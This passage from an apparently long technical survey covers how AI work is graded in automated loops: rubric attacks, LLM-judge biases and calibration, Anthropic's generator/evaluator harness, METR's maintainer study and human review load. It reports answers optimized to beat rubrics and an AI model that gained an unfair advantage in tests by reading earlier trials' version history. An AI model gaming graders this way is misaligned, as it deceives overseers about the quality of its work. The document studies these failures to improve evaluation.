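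Detailed criteria weren't always safer. Qin and colleagues also tried one crude rubric on all 45 hard tasks. It rewarded decisive, well-cited answers, penalized hedging, and failed on 64% of the tasks. Seven of the eleven models did no better with rubrics written for each task. A likely reason is that a specific criterion, such as "state the threshold", shows the attacker which unsupported claim to make. Rubrics derived from the certificates never failed on these tasks, but the same certificates also defined failure.

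Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate for all three models tested, from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet 5's drop was statistically significant, and only before correction for multiple tests. Whether a rubric fails also depends partly on luck. When Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of 45 hard tasks, 27 of the tasks had some rubrics that failed and some that held, so a single rubric is weak evidence of how well a model writes them.

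The absolute rates are even less certain, because a language model decided whether each answer broke the certificate. Qin and colleagues changed only this model, using the same 45 rubrics, attacking answers and scores each time. The failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These tests also assume an attacker that has read the rubric and is trying to beat it. In a small trial, a model that hadn't seen the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks, and the loop kept the answer with the highest rubric score. The kept answer broke the certificate in five tasks (28%), compared with 44% for an answer picked at random. Those were the five tasks in which the model had written no honest answer.

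## Language models as judges

A language-model judge can apply a rubric, as the verifiers in the previous section did, but it can also give an overall score or choose the better of two answers.

### Ways to set up a judge

| Set-up | What the judge does | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | Grades one candidate on a scale, or as pass or fail | Gates, stopping rules and tracking quality over time |
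| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two candidates | Choosing between the current version and a new one |
| Reference answer | Compares the candidate with a known good answer | Questions with one right answer and many ways to phrase it |
| One judge per criterion | Grades a single dimension in each call | Work with several distinct qualities, when the loop needs to know which one fell short |
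| Panel | Several models grade the same candidate and vote | Important decisions, and checks on a cheaper judge |
| Judge with tools | Operates the product before grading it | Websites and apps whose faults appear only in use |

Scoring candidates one at a time takes one call per candidate, while comparing every pair among 20 candidates takes 190 comparisons, or 380 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A comparison also doesn't show whether the winner is acceptable, because both programs may be broken. A loop that selects by comparison therefore needs a separate check before it accepts anything.

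Comparisons can also exaggerate small differences. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged 29 pairs of good answers, comparing each pair 50 times and separately scoring each answer 50 times. The two sides averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, with no statistically significant difference, yet the judges often named a consistent winner. The scores may have missed real differences because they were so close to the top of the scale. Still, a loop that replaces its current version every time it loses a comparison may make many changes for almost no gain.

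A judge with a reference answer doesn't have to solve the problem itself, but the prompt has to carefully define what counts as a match. A sample grader in OpenAI's documentation gives 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for an answer with a somewhat similar meaning, and 0 otherwise. Read literally, these instructions give 0.5 to a correct answer that is worded differently.

Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each dimension, rather than one judge for all of them, and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. The loop then needs a rule for such answers, such as sending them to a person. If it counts them as passes, candidates can pass by being hard to assess.

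A panel of judges helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. If three judges each err independently on 20% of candidates, their majority verdict errs on about 10%. If they all err on the same candidates, the majority verdict still errs on 20%.

### Order effects

Many judges favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgements. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time, and they measured order bias as the distance from one half. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose the answer in the same position in 69% of comparisons. Small and cheap models tended to do worst, but newer models weren't always better. GPT-5.4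 had a bias of 0.083, compared with 0.045 for the older GPT-4o.

An average like this can hide inconsistent verdicts, because a bias towards the first answer on some pairs cancels a bias towards the second on others. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that swapping the answers produced inconsistent verdicts in 25% of individual pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen model and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

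Position bias also depends on the task. In a test on summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict when the order was swapped. The model chose the second position both times in 794 of these pairs and the first position both times in only one. On the general chat questions that Norman and colleagues used, the same model's bias was a modest 0.041.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that order matters most when the candidates are close in quality. They usually are close once a loop has made the easy improvements. If a loop always shows the new version in the position its judge favours, and the judge's bias is as large as Qwen's, an edit that changes nothing would win at least 69% of the time. The true rate is probably higher, because 69% is an average that includes pairs with an obvious winner,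 where order matters less.

A judge can identify the flaw in an answer and still choose that answer when the two options are shown in the opposite order. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models choose between a sound research design and a version with a planted flaw. In some cases, a model chose the sound design in only one order. When this happened with Claude Opus 4.6, its reasons for the correct choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, as judged by another model.

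The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree, which doubles the number of judge calls. Randomizing the order takes only one call per pair and ensures that neither response benefits from its position on average, but individual verdicts can still be wrong.

Order also affects judges that score one answer at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) traces the effect to the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores, or the criteria if there are several. Its remedy for a five-point scale is to ask the judge ten times, arranging the scores so that each one appears equally often in each position.

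### Length, family and leniency

Recent judges show little direct preference for long answers. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between length difference and verdict for every judge, whereas studies from 2023 had reported large effects. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer answer won 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons. Neither result separates the effect of length from that of quality, and both come from answers that had not been optimized against the judge in a loop. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, training on rubric scores more than doubled answer length, so a loop should track length even if its judge seems to have no length preference at the start.

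A model's preference for its own work is harder to measure, because a strong model's answers may deserve the high ratings it gives them. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) therefore used pairs of answers of equal quality. Of 20 models, 8 favoured their own answers, 9 favoured the other model's and 3 were nearly neutral. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how judges ranked their own medical answers with how outside judges ranked the same answers, and found that every judge favoured its own work. Hiding the names of the models removed only about 8% of the bias, so most of it seems to come from the content or style of the answers.

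The preference can extend to related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for quality and found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their own family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found signs of the same effect among Qwen-based models that grade image descriptions. Earlier work summarized in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) suggests that rubrics don't remove it. A judge from another family is a sensible default, but it needs testing too, because the size and direction of these biases vary widely.

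A lenient judge has a high false-pass rate, and its leniency can vary with the model it is grading. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult exam questions. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a Youden's index of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. It was especially likely to accept Gemma's wrong answers.

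### Disagreement between repeated runs

In Yagubyan's experiment, a judge's verdict differed from its own majority verdict in 13.6% of comparisons on average. The median rate per pair was lower, at 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but the rate exceeded 20% for more than a quarter of the pairs and reached 56% in one case. Some of this variation may come from the order of the answers, which Yagubyan randomized between trials.

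In a small study of two inexpensive models judging pairs of answers chosen to be close, a majority vote needed 11 repeats on average to match the verdict from all 50 trials with 95% probability. The most variable pairs needed 15. Setting the temperature (which controls the randomness of a model's output) to zero reduced the disagreement between repeats but didn't eliminate it. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed a quarter of the majority verdicts tested. The two judges agreed on only 76% of pairs. Because the pairs were chosen to be close, judges should be steadier when one answer is clearly better.

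Running a judge several times reduces random error but can't correct consistent error. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for reliability between runs, yet had order biases above 0.10.

### Calibrating a judge against people

Calibration means comparing a judge's verdicts with those of a reference grader, usually human experts, to estimate how often the judge errs. The candidates they grade should come from the loop itself and include enough bad ones to measure how often the judge passes bad work. The experts should grade without seeing the judge's verdicts. The next section covers how well experts agree with one another.

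The designer then splits the labels at random, for example using 100 of 300 labels to tune the judge and the other 200 to test it. To tune the judge, the designer reads the cases where it disagrees with the experts and revises the prompt. OpenAI suggests including examples of great, fair and poor answers, and checking that the judge ranks answers in the same order as the experts.

When the prompt is final, the designer measures the TPR and FPR on the other 200 labels. A prompt tuned on those labels would look better than it is, for the same reason that a loop overstates the score of its winning candidate. If the results lead to another revision, the designer needs new labels for the next test.

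Overall agreement with people is a poor substitute for the two error rates, because if most candidates are good, a judge that passes everything will agree with the experts most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a common benchmark for judges, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Part of the gap between the two figures probably comes from ties, which the 85% excludes. With two equally common verdicts and no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

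A public ranking of judges can't replace labels from the loop's own task. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognize objectively correct answers.

### The corrected pass rate

If p is again the true share of good candidates, then:

observed pass rate = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR

Solving for p gives the corrected pass rate:

p = (observed − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

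Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20 passes 70% of candidates. The corrected pass rate is (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 71.4%. The correction is small because the false passes and false fails nearly cancel. If the same judge passed 30% of candidates, the corrected rate would be only 14.3%.

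Suppose the loop runs for a few more rounds and the observed rate rises from 70% to 76%. With the old error rates, the corrected rate is 80%, an apparent gain of almost nine points. But optimization may have favoured candidates with faults that the judge misses. If that has raised the FPR from 0.20 to 0.41, the corrected rate is (0.76 − 0.41) / (0.90 − 0.41), or 71.4%, the same as before these rounds.

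The judge's pass rate is 76% in both cases, so distinguishing them requires fresh labels. A random sample of 200 new candidates would contain about 57 bad ones. The judge would pass about 11 of these at the old false positive rate and about 23 at the new one, a difference large enough to raise the alarm.

### An honest error bar

The corrected rate is uncertain because both the judged candidates and the labelled ones are samples. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as:

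[observed·(1 − observed)/n + (1 − p)²·FPR·(1 − FPR)/m₀ + p²·TPR·(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here n is the number of candidates that only the judge has graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good candidates with human labels. With 1,000 judged candidates and 100 labels of each kind, the 95% interval around 71.4% extends about 8 points either way. Judging an unlimited number of candidates would only narrow it to about 7 points either way, because the TPR and FPR would remain uncertain.

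A pass rate from human grades of 200 randomly chosen candidates would be accurate to within about 6 points. Using this judge to estimate the pass rate is therefore worse than using human grades alone, although the loop still needs the judge to grade every candidate. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two answers. None of seven judges was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat one based only on the same number of human labels. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

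Combining the two kinds of label works better. Prediction-powered inference starts with the human pass rate on a random sample, then uses the judge to estimate whether that sample was easier or harder than the rest:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the sample)

A version called PPI++ chooses the weight λ to minimize the variance. Suppose people pass 73% of 200 sampled candidates, while the judge passes 72% of the same 200 and 70% of another 1,000. The sample seems to have been slightly easier than the rest. With the error rates in the example, the best λ is about 0.57, so the estimate is 73 − 0.57 × 2, or 71.9%, with a 95% interval of about 5 points either way. The judge's verdicts add about as much precision as another 130 human labels would. If the judge were useless, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would rely on the human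 labels alone.

*DIAL* (2026) takes a similar approach to comparisons between two answers. It corrects several judges' verdicts for order effects, combines them with a limited number of human comparisons, and includes the uncertainty from both steps in the result.

These intervals account for sampling error but not for mistakes by the human graders. They also assume the loop didn't use the same tasks to select the candidate.

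### Why old labels can mislead

The corrected pass rate allows the share of good candidates to change, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR stay the same, whereas prediction-powered inference needs labels from the candidates it is assessing. Lee and colleagues prefer the corrected pass rate because human labels are expensive and teams tend to reuse them while the work being graded changes.

Fiedler shows what can happen when the error rates do change. On the biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows several estimates of this gap, with Mistral Large as the judge.

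| Estimate | Gemma minus Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Reusing one set of error rates made the judge's error much worse and put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. The formula divides by TPR − FPR, which is small when the judge is weak, so a mismatch in the error rates then has a larger effect. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overestimated the difference between the two, and its interval excluded the true value. No method gave a satisfactory result with a judge this poor at grading Gemma's answers.

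Successive versions in a loop can differ as two separate models do. Fiedler recommends reporting the true positive rate, false positive rate and Youden's index separately for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims if the index is low or differs between models. In a loop, this means labelling some of the output from each important new version before reporting a gain.

### Anthropic's generator and evaluator

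In March 2026, Anthropic published *Harness design for long-running application development*, an engineer's account of a loop in which one agent builds software and another grades it. The engineer is Prithvi Rajasekaran, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development*.

Rajasekaran found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was obviously mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test can determine whether the work is good. Using a separate agent as the evaluator didn't remove the leniency, because that agent was also a language model and tended to be generous to work by language models. But making a separate evaluator strict proved much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

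The first experiments concerned the design of web pages. Rajasekaran gave four criteria to both agents:

| Criterion | What the evaluator looks for |
|---|---|
| Design quality | Colours, type, layout and images that form a coherent whole with a distinct identity |
| Originality | Deliberate choices instead of templates, library defaults and typical AI patterns |
| Craft | Competent typography, spacing, colour harmony and contrast |
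| Functionality | Users can find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing |

The first two counted for more, because Claude already did well on the others. Examples with detailed scores showed the evaluator how Rajasekaran would grade. The evaluator also had Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, so it could use the live page and take screenshots before scoring. Each run went through 5 to 15 versions and took up to four hours.

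Some of the improvement came from the wording of the criteria rather than from the grading. The first versions, made before any feedback, were already better than pages made without the criteria. The phrase "museum quality" pushed the designs towards looking alike. Scores generally rose from one version to the next, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one.

For complete applications, a third agent, the planner, expanded a short request into a specification. The generator then built one feature at a time. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed on testable criteria for the finished work, as many as 27 for a single stage. The evaluator clicked through the running application and checked its database and APIs. It graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and the stage failed if any score fell below its minimum, however high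 the others were.

The first evaluator was too lenient. It found real faults but then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong, revised its prompt, and considered the grading reasonable after several rounds. This resembles the tuning stage of calibration, but the post doesn't report a test on separate labels, so the evaluator's true and false positive rates are unknown.

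| Run | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game maker, single agent (Opus 4.5) | 20 minutes | $9 | Game didn't respond to the player's input |
| Game maker, full system (Opus 4.5) | 6 hours | $200 | Playable game, with rough physics and a wall that blocked the player |
| Music program, simplified system (Opus 4.6) | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 | Working arrangement view, mixer and playback, but far from professional software |

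The evaluator's reports were specific enough for the generator to act on. In the game maker, the evaluator found that a tool for filling a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the user started and stopped dragging. In the music program, it found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't capture sound.

The evaluator's three grading passes over the music program cost $10.39, or 8% of the total. The two extra rounds of building that followed its first two reports cost $42.77, about four times as much.

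With the more capable Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran stopped dividing the work into stages and had the evaluator grade the whole build. The evaluator was no longer needed for tasks the generator could do well alone, but it still helped with harder ones. Rajasekaran therefore concluded that the evaluator is worth its cost only for tasks the current model can't do reliably.

The published comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator. It ran each system only once, and the full system also had a planner, a 16-feature specification and 22 times the budget. A single agent with a $200 budget might have closed some of the gap. Rajasekaran also designed the system, tuned the evaluator to personal taste and judged the results. Because Claude both built and graded the work, the comparison doesn't test whether an evaluator from another model family would be stricter. A fair test would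 give the same specifications and budget to a self-grading agent, a pair of Claude agents and a mixed pair, run each many times, and have people grade the results without knowing which system made them.

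## Review by people

People who calibrate a language-model judge treat the human labels as correct. Most open-ended work has no better reference, but human reviewers make mistakes too, and an automated loop can produce far more work than they have time to check.

### What reviewers do in a loop

Most directly, people grade candidates, and the loop acts on each verdict. They can also supply the labels for calibrating an automatic grader. A mistake in these labels does more damage than a mistake in grading one candidate, because it can affect every verdict the grader gives afterwards. Anthropic recommends reserving structured studies with trained raters for this calibration and for subjective outputs. Descript, which makes a video editor, moved from manual grading to language-model graders. Its product team defines the criteria, and people periodically recalibrate the graders.

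Approving a release is a separate job, in which a reviewer decides whether one version is good enough to ship. Approval is weak evidence that a change works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 agent-written performance fixes that open-source projects had merged. Only 18 met the study's criterion for a real gain, and 9 brought no significant gain or made performance worse. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 merged pull requests from agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. When merged, the pull requests that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the rest.

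People also read transcripts to find failures that nobody had listed. In one customer-service test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and the grader failed it. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the version history left by earlier trials. The first case is a false fail and the second can produce false passes, but people can't detect either from the score alone. Anthropic suggests reading a sample of transcripts every week. This is slow and its coverage is uneven, so it is more useful for finding new checks to add than for measuring how common a fault is.

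### METR's study of merge decisions

In March 2026, METR compared the tests in SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed and were included only to check for false fails. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged when the issues were new.

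METR hid who had written each patch, though the maintainers knew that some came from people. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. They reviewed different patches for the same issue in separate rounds, and METR found no sign that seeing an issue again made them stricter or more lenient.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. Many of the rejected ones were near misses, since about 85% of all the human patches got a progress estimate of at least 80%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% acceptance counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the AI patches' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below their automated score (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before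 it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the AI patches passed the tests and the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

Dividing by 0.68 corrects the pass rate as one would for a judge that never passes bad work. Under that assumption, about 58% of the patches that passed the tests deserved merging. If the maintainers accepted one in ten bad patches, the figure would be about 51%, and the gap between tests and maintainers would be wider.

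METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is based on only 47 patches and has a 95% interval of about 55% to 81%. At those limits, the gap would be roughly 16 or 30 points, so the tests overstate acceptance even with the smaller gap. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so a strict reviewer could account for part of the difference between projects.

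The reasons for rejection fell into three main categories:

| Reason | What the maintainer found |
|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch doesn't resolve the issue, or has bugs |
| Breaks other code | The patch damages something outside the issue |
| Code quality | The code is verbose or ignores the project's standards |

The tests should have caught the first two faults, so patches with those faults were false passes even for what the benchmark aims to measure. The tests never measured the third. The mix of reasons for rejection changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also had more rejections for core functionality. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in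 that respect.

METR cautions that each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch when asked for changes. It therefore doesn't claim that the models are incapable of mergeable work, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. METR also notes that the maintainers worked without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on every proposed change, though they knew that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. They were asked to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. Some maintainers may have recognized an old human patch or the style of an AI model.

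The study also counts every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. The check on the 31 failed patches supports this, since only one of the 27 issues involved a valid patch, but METR hadn't chosen those patches at random. The newest model dates from 2025, so the figures don't describe today's agents. The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. The main analysis estimated growth of 9.6 points a year, but the estimate fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis included only models that were state of the art at release.

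### Reviewer noise and Cohen's kappa

The 68% mixes disagreement between people with changes in a project's standards and the unusual review conditions. Having two people grade the same items independently isolates the disagreement. Some of their agreement will be luck, which Cohen's kappa removes:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) repeats the convention that a kappa between 0.6 and 0.8 is "substantial" and one above 0.8 is "high".

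Suppose two reviewers each pass 80 of 100 items and agree on 74:

| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer passes** | 67 | 13 |
| **First reviewer fails** | 13 | 7 |

If the two reviewers gave their verdicts at random, at the same rates, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of items. They actually agree on 74%, so kappa is only (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.19. It is so low because the second reviewer fails only 7 of the 20 items that the first fails in the table, and chance alone would produce 4.

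A low kappa can result from reviewers giving nearly every item the same label, rather than from poor reviewing. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of labels but had a kappa of 0.067, because they marked almost everything as correct. An adjusted kappa, which in effect treats both verdicts as equally common, was 0.853. Neither number shows whether the experts can recognize a bad item, since the sample contained so few. Publishing the full table of labels and including enough bad items in the sample is more informative.

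People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators who graded the same question twice gave the same grade 82% of the time, though the test used only five repeated questions.

 

These errors matter most when a team treats one reviewer's verdicts as the truth. Suppose the two reviewers in the example err independently, and equally often on good and bad items. Agreement of 74% then means each errs on about 15% of items and about 93 of the 100 items are good. About 14 of the 20 items that a reviewer fails would be good. A perfect judge would pass those 14, and a team that trusted the reviewer would record a false-pass rate of 72%. Tuning the judge to lower that rate would make it reproduce the reviewer's mistakes. A majority vote of three such reviewers errs on only about 6% of items, but nearly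 half of its rejections would still be wrong because bad items are rare.

Disagreement can also reflect real differences of opinion. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) argues that accuracy against a single "true" label reveals little on subjective tasks, and compares a model's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another. For pass/fail tasks, Anthropic's standard is that two experts should independently reach the same verdict. If they don't, the task or the criterion may need rewriting before anyone blames the reviewers or the judge.

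### Criteria that change during grading

Reviewers may also change their minds about what counts as good. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed nine practitioners building graders for a model that had to name and describe up to three well-known entities in a tweet. The practitioners marked outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen selected automatic checks that matched their marks. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is long out of date, but the main finding is about the people grading its outputs.

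People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine participants in their study wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of fault, and also reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them first failed any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. One of them twice failed an output mainly to stay consistent with earlier grades.

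Reviewers may apply different standards at the start and end of a session, and a judge tuned on labels from both has no consistent standard to learn. Shankar and colleagues suggest regrading earlier outputs after the criteria change. A team can also revise its criteria freely on one batch, then keep them unchanged while grading a fresh batch for calibration.

The change from "all" to "most" brought the standard closer to what the model was already producing. If reviewers in a loop relax their criteria like this each round, the pass rate can rise while the work stays the same. Mixing some old candidates into each new batch, without marking them as old, would expose the drift. The sessions lasted at most 40 minutes, too short to show whether criteria settle with more practice, though Shankar and colleagues doubt that they ever fully do.

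### Blinded comparison by experts

Reviewers who compare pieces of work don't need a fixed pass mark. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used this method in OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional. They ranked the work and explained their choices. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons.

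The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Experts considered style and appearance as well as correctness, so a loop that optimizes for their ratings can raise them without improving the work.

Each comparison took over an hour on average. With three outputs per task and three graders per output, evaluating each model required 1,980 comparisons, or about 2,000 hours of expert time if the experts judged each one separately. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore built an automatic grader based on GPT-5. They scored agreement as 1 for the same verdict, 0.5 when only one side called a tie, and 0 for opposite verdicts. The grader's agreement with experts averaged 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between experts.

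The scale makes the two figures look closer than they are, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. Counting only the points above 50%, the automatic grader scored about three-quarters as high as the experts. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. If a model nearly always loses, a grader that always chose the human's work would agree with the experts most of the time.

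The grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, where a loop would most need it to be reliable. This is consistent with the tendency of models to favour their own output. The figures also exclude 12 tasks that the grader couldn't grade dependably, for example because they required internet access or a programming language other than Python. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) replaced them with language-model judges, and three such judges agreed with one another on 72.3% to 77.2% of verdicts. This measures consistency between models, which may share the same errors.

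### Choosing what to review

People can't review everything, and what they can learn from a sample depends on how it was chosen. In a random sample, every candidate has the same chance of selection, so the share of bad work in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share overall. A targeted sample concentrates on suspicious cases, such as those that drew a complaint, and a disagreement-based sample on candidates that two automatic graders judged differently.

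Suppose two judges grade 1,000 candidates and disagree on 200. Of those 200, 80 are bad. Of the 800 on which the judges agree, 40 have a fault that both missed. The true share of bad work is therefore 12%. With time for 200 reviews, a team could expect these results:

| Candidates reviewed | Bad ones found | Share of sample that is bad | Estimate for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | 24 | 12% | 12%, give or take 4.0 points |
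| All 200 disagreements | 80 | 40% | None |
| 100 random agreements and 100 random disagreements | 45 | 22.5% | 12%, give or take 3.5 points, after weighting |

Reviewing all the disagreements finds the most faults but gives no information about the other 800 cases, where the judges agree. This matters in an iteration loop because candidates that both judges wrongly accept are the most likely to be kept.

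The mixed sample contains nearly twice as many faults as the random one and still gives an unbiased estimate. Each reviewed agreement had a one-in-eight chance of selection, so it stands for eight candidates, and each reviewed disagreement stands for two. The estimated number of bad candidates is 5 × 8 + 40 × 2, or 120. This method, called Horvitz–Thompson weighting, works for any sample, including a targeted one, if the team chooses at random with known probabilities and every candidate has some chance of selection.

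*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies the same principle to groups based on a model's stated confidence. The estimate remains valid even if the confidence is badly calibrated, because the confidence is only used to sort outputs into groups. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) discusses the problem with very small probabilities of review. If the team reviewed only 5 of the 800 agreements, a single bad one would count as 160. The estimate would still be right on average, but any one result could be far off.

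When users complain about or flag responses, the team usually doesn't know how likely each response was to be reported. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) simulates this by making responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be selected as others. If 20% of all responses were bad, about 33% of such a sample would be. The team can't detect this bias from the labels alone, or confirm that a correction has removed it. Complaints are therefore useful for finding faults, but the team needs a separate random sample to estimate how common those faults are.

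### When work grows faster than review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached the goal ten months later, when about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI-written work.

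| Measure | Starting level | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per month | 1 (early 2025) | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 (early 2025) | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human reviewer's written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. If the percentages also start from early 2025, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

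He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. *Who Finishes the Job?* found higher odds of later fixes, but it studied public projects and linked each change more directly to its repair, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The company also gave developers unlimited access to AI tools, so its experience may not be typical.

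Public projects show a similar lack of recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found none for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. Of the pull requests with a review, 59% were reviewed only by agents. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

Adding AI reviewers doesn't seem to be enough to help developers keep up with review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large company. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, and respondents who used AI for review were no less likely to have difficulty keeping up. This is only a correlation, and developers with the heaviest loads may be the most likely to try such tools. Only 9% of those invited responded.

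Respondents rated more support for review from organizations and more checking by authors before they submit as the most helpful changes. In interviews, developers also favoured saving human attention for the most important concerns, such as design and intent. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and tracking the code that people no longer read. Reviewing a random sample of the changes that skip human review would show how much bad work gets through.

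## Monitoring and experiments with real users

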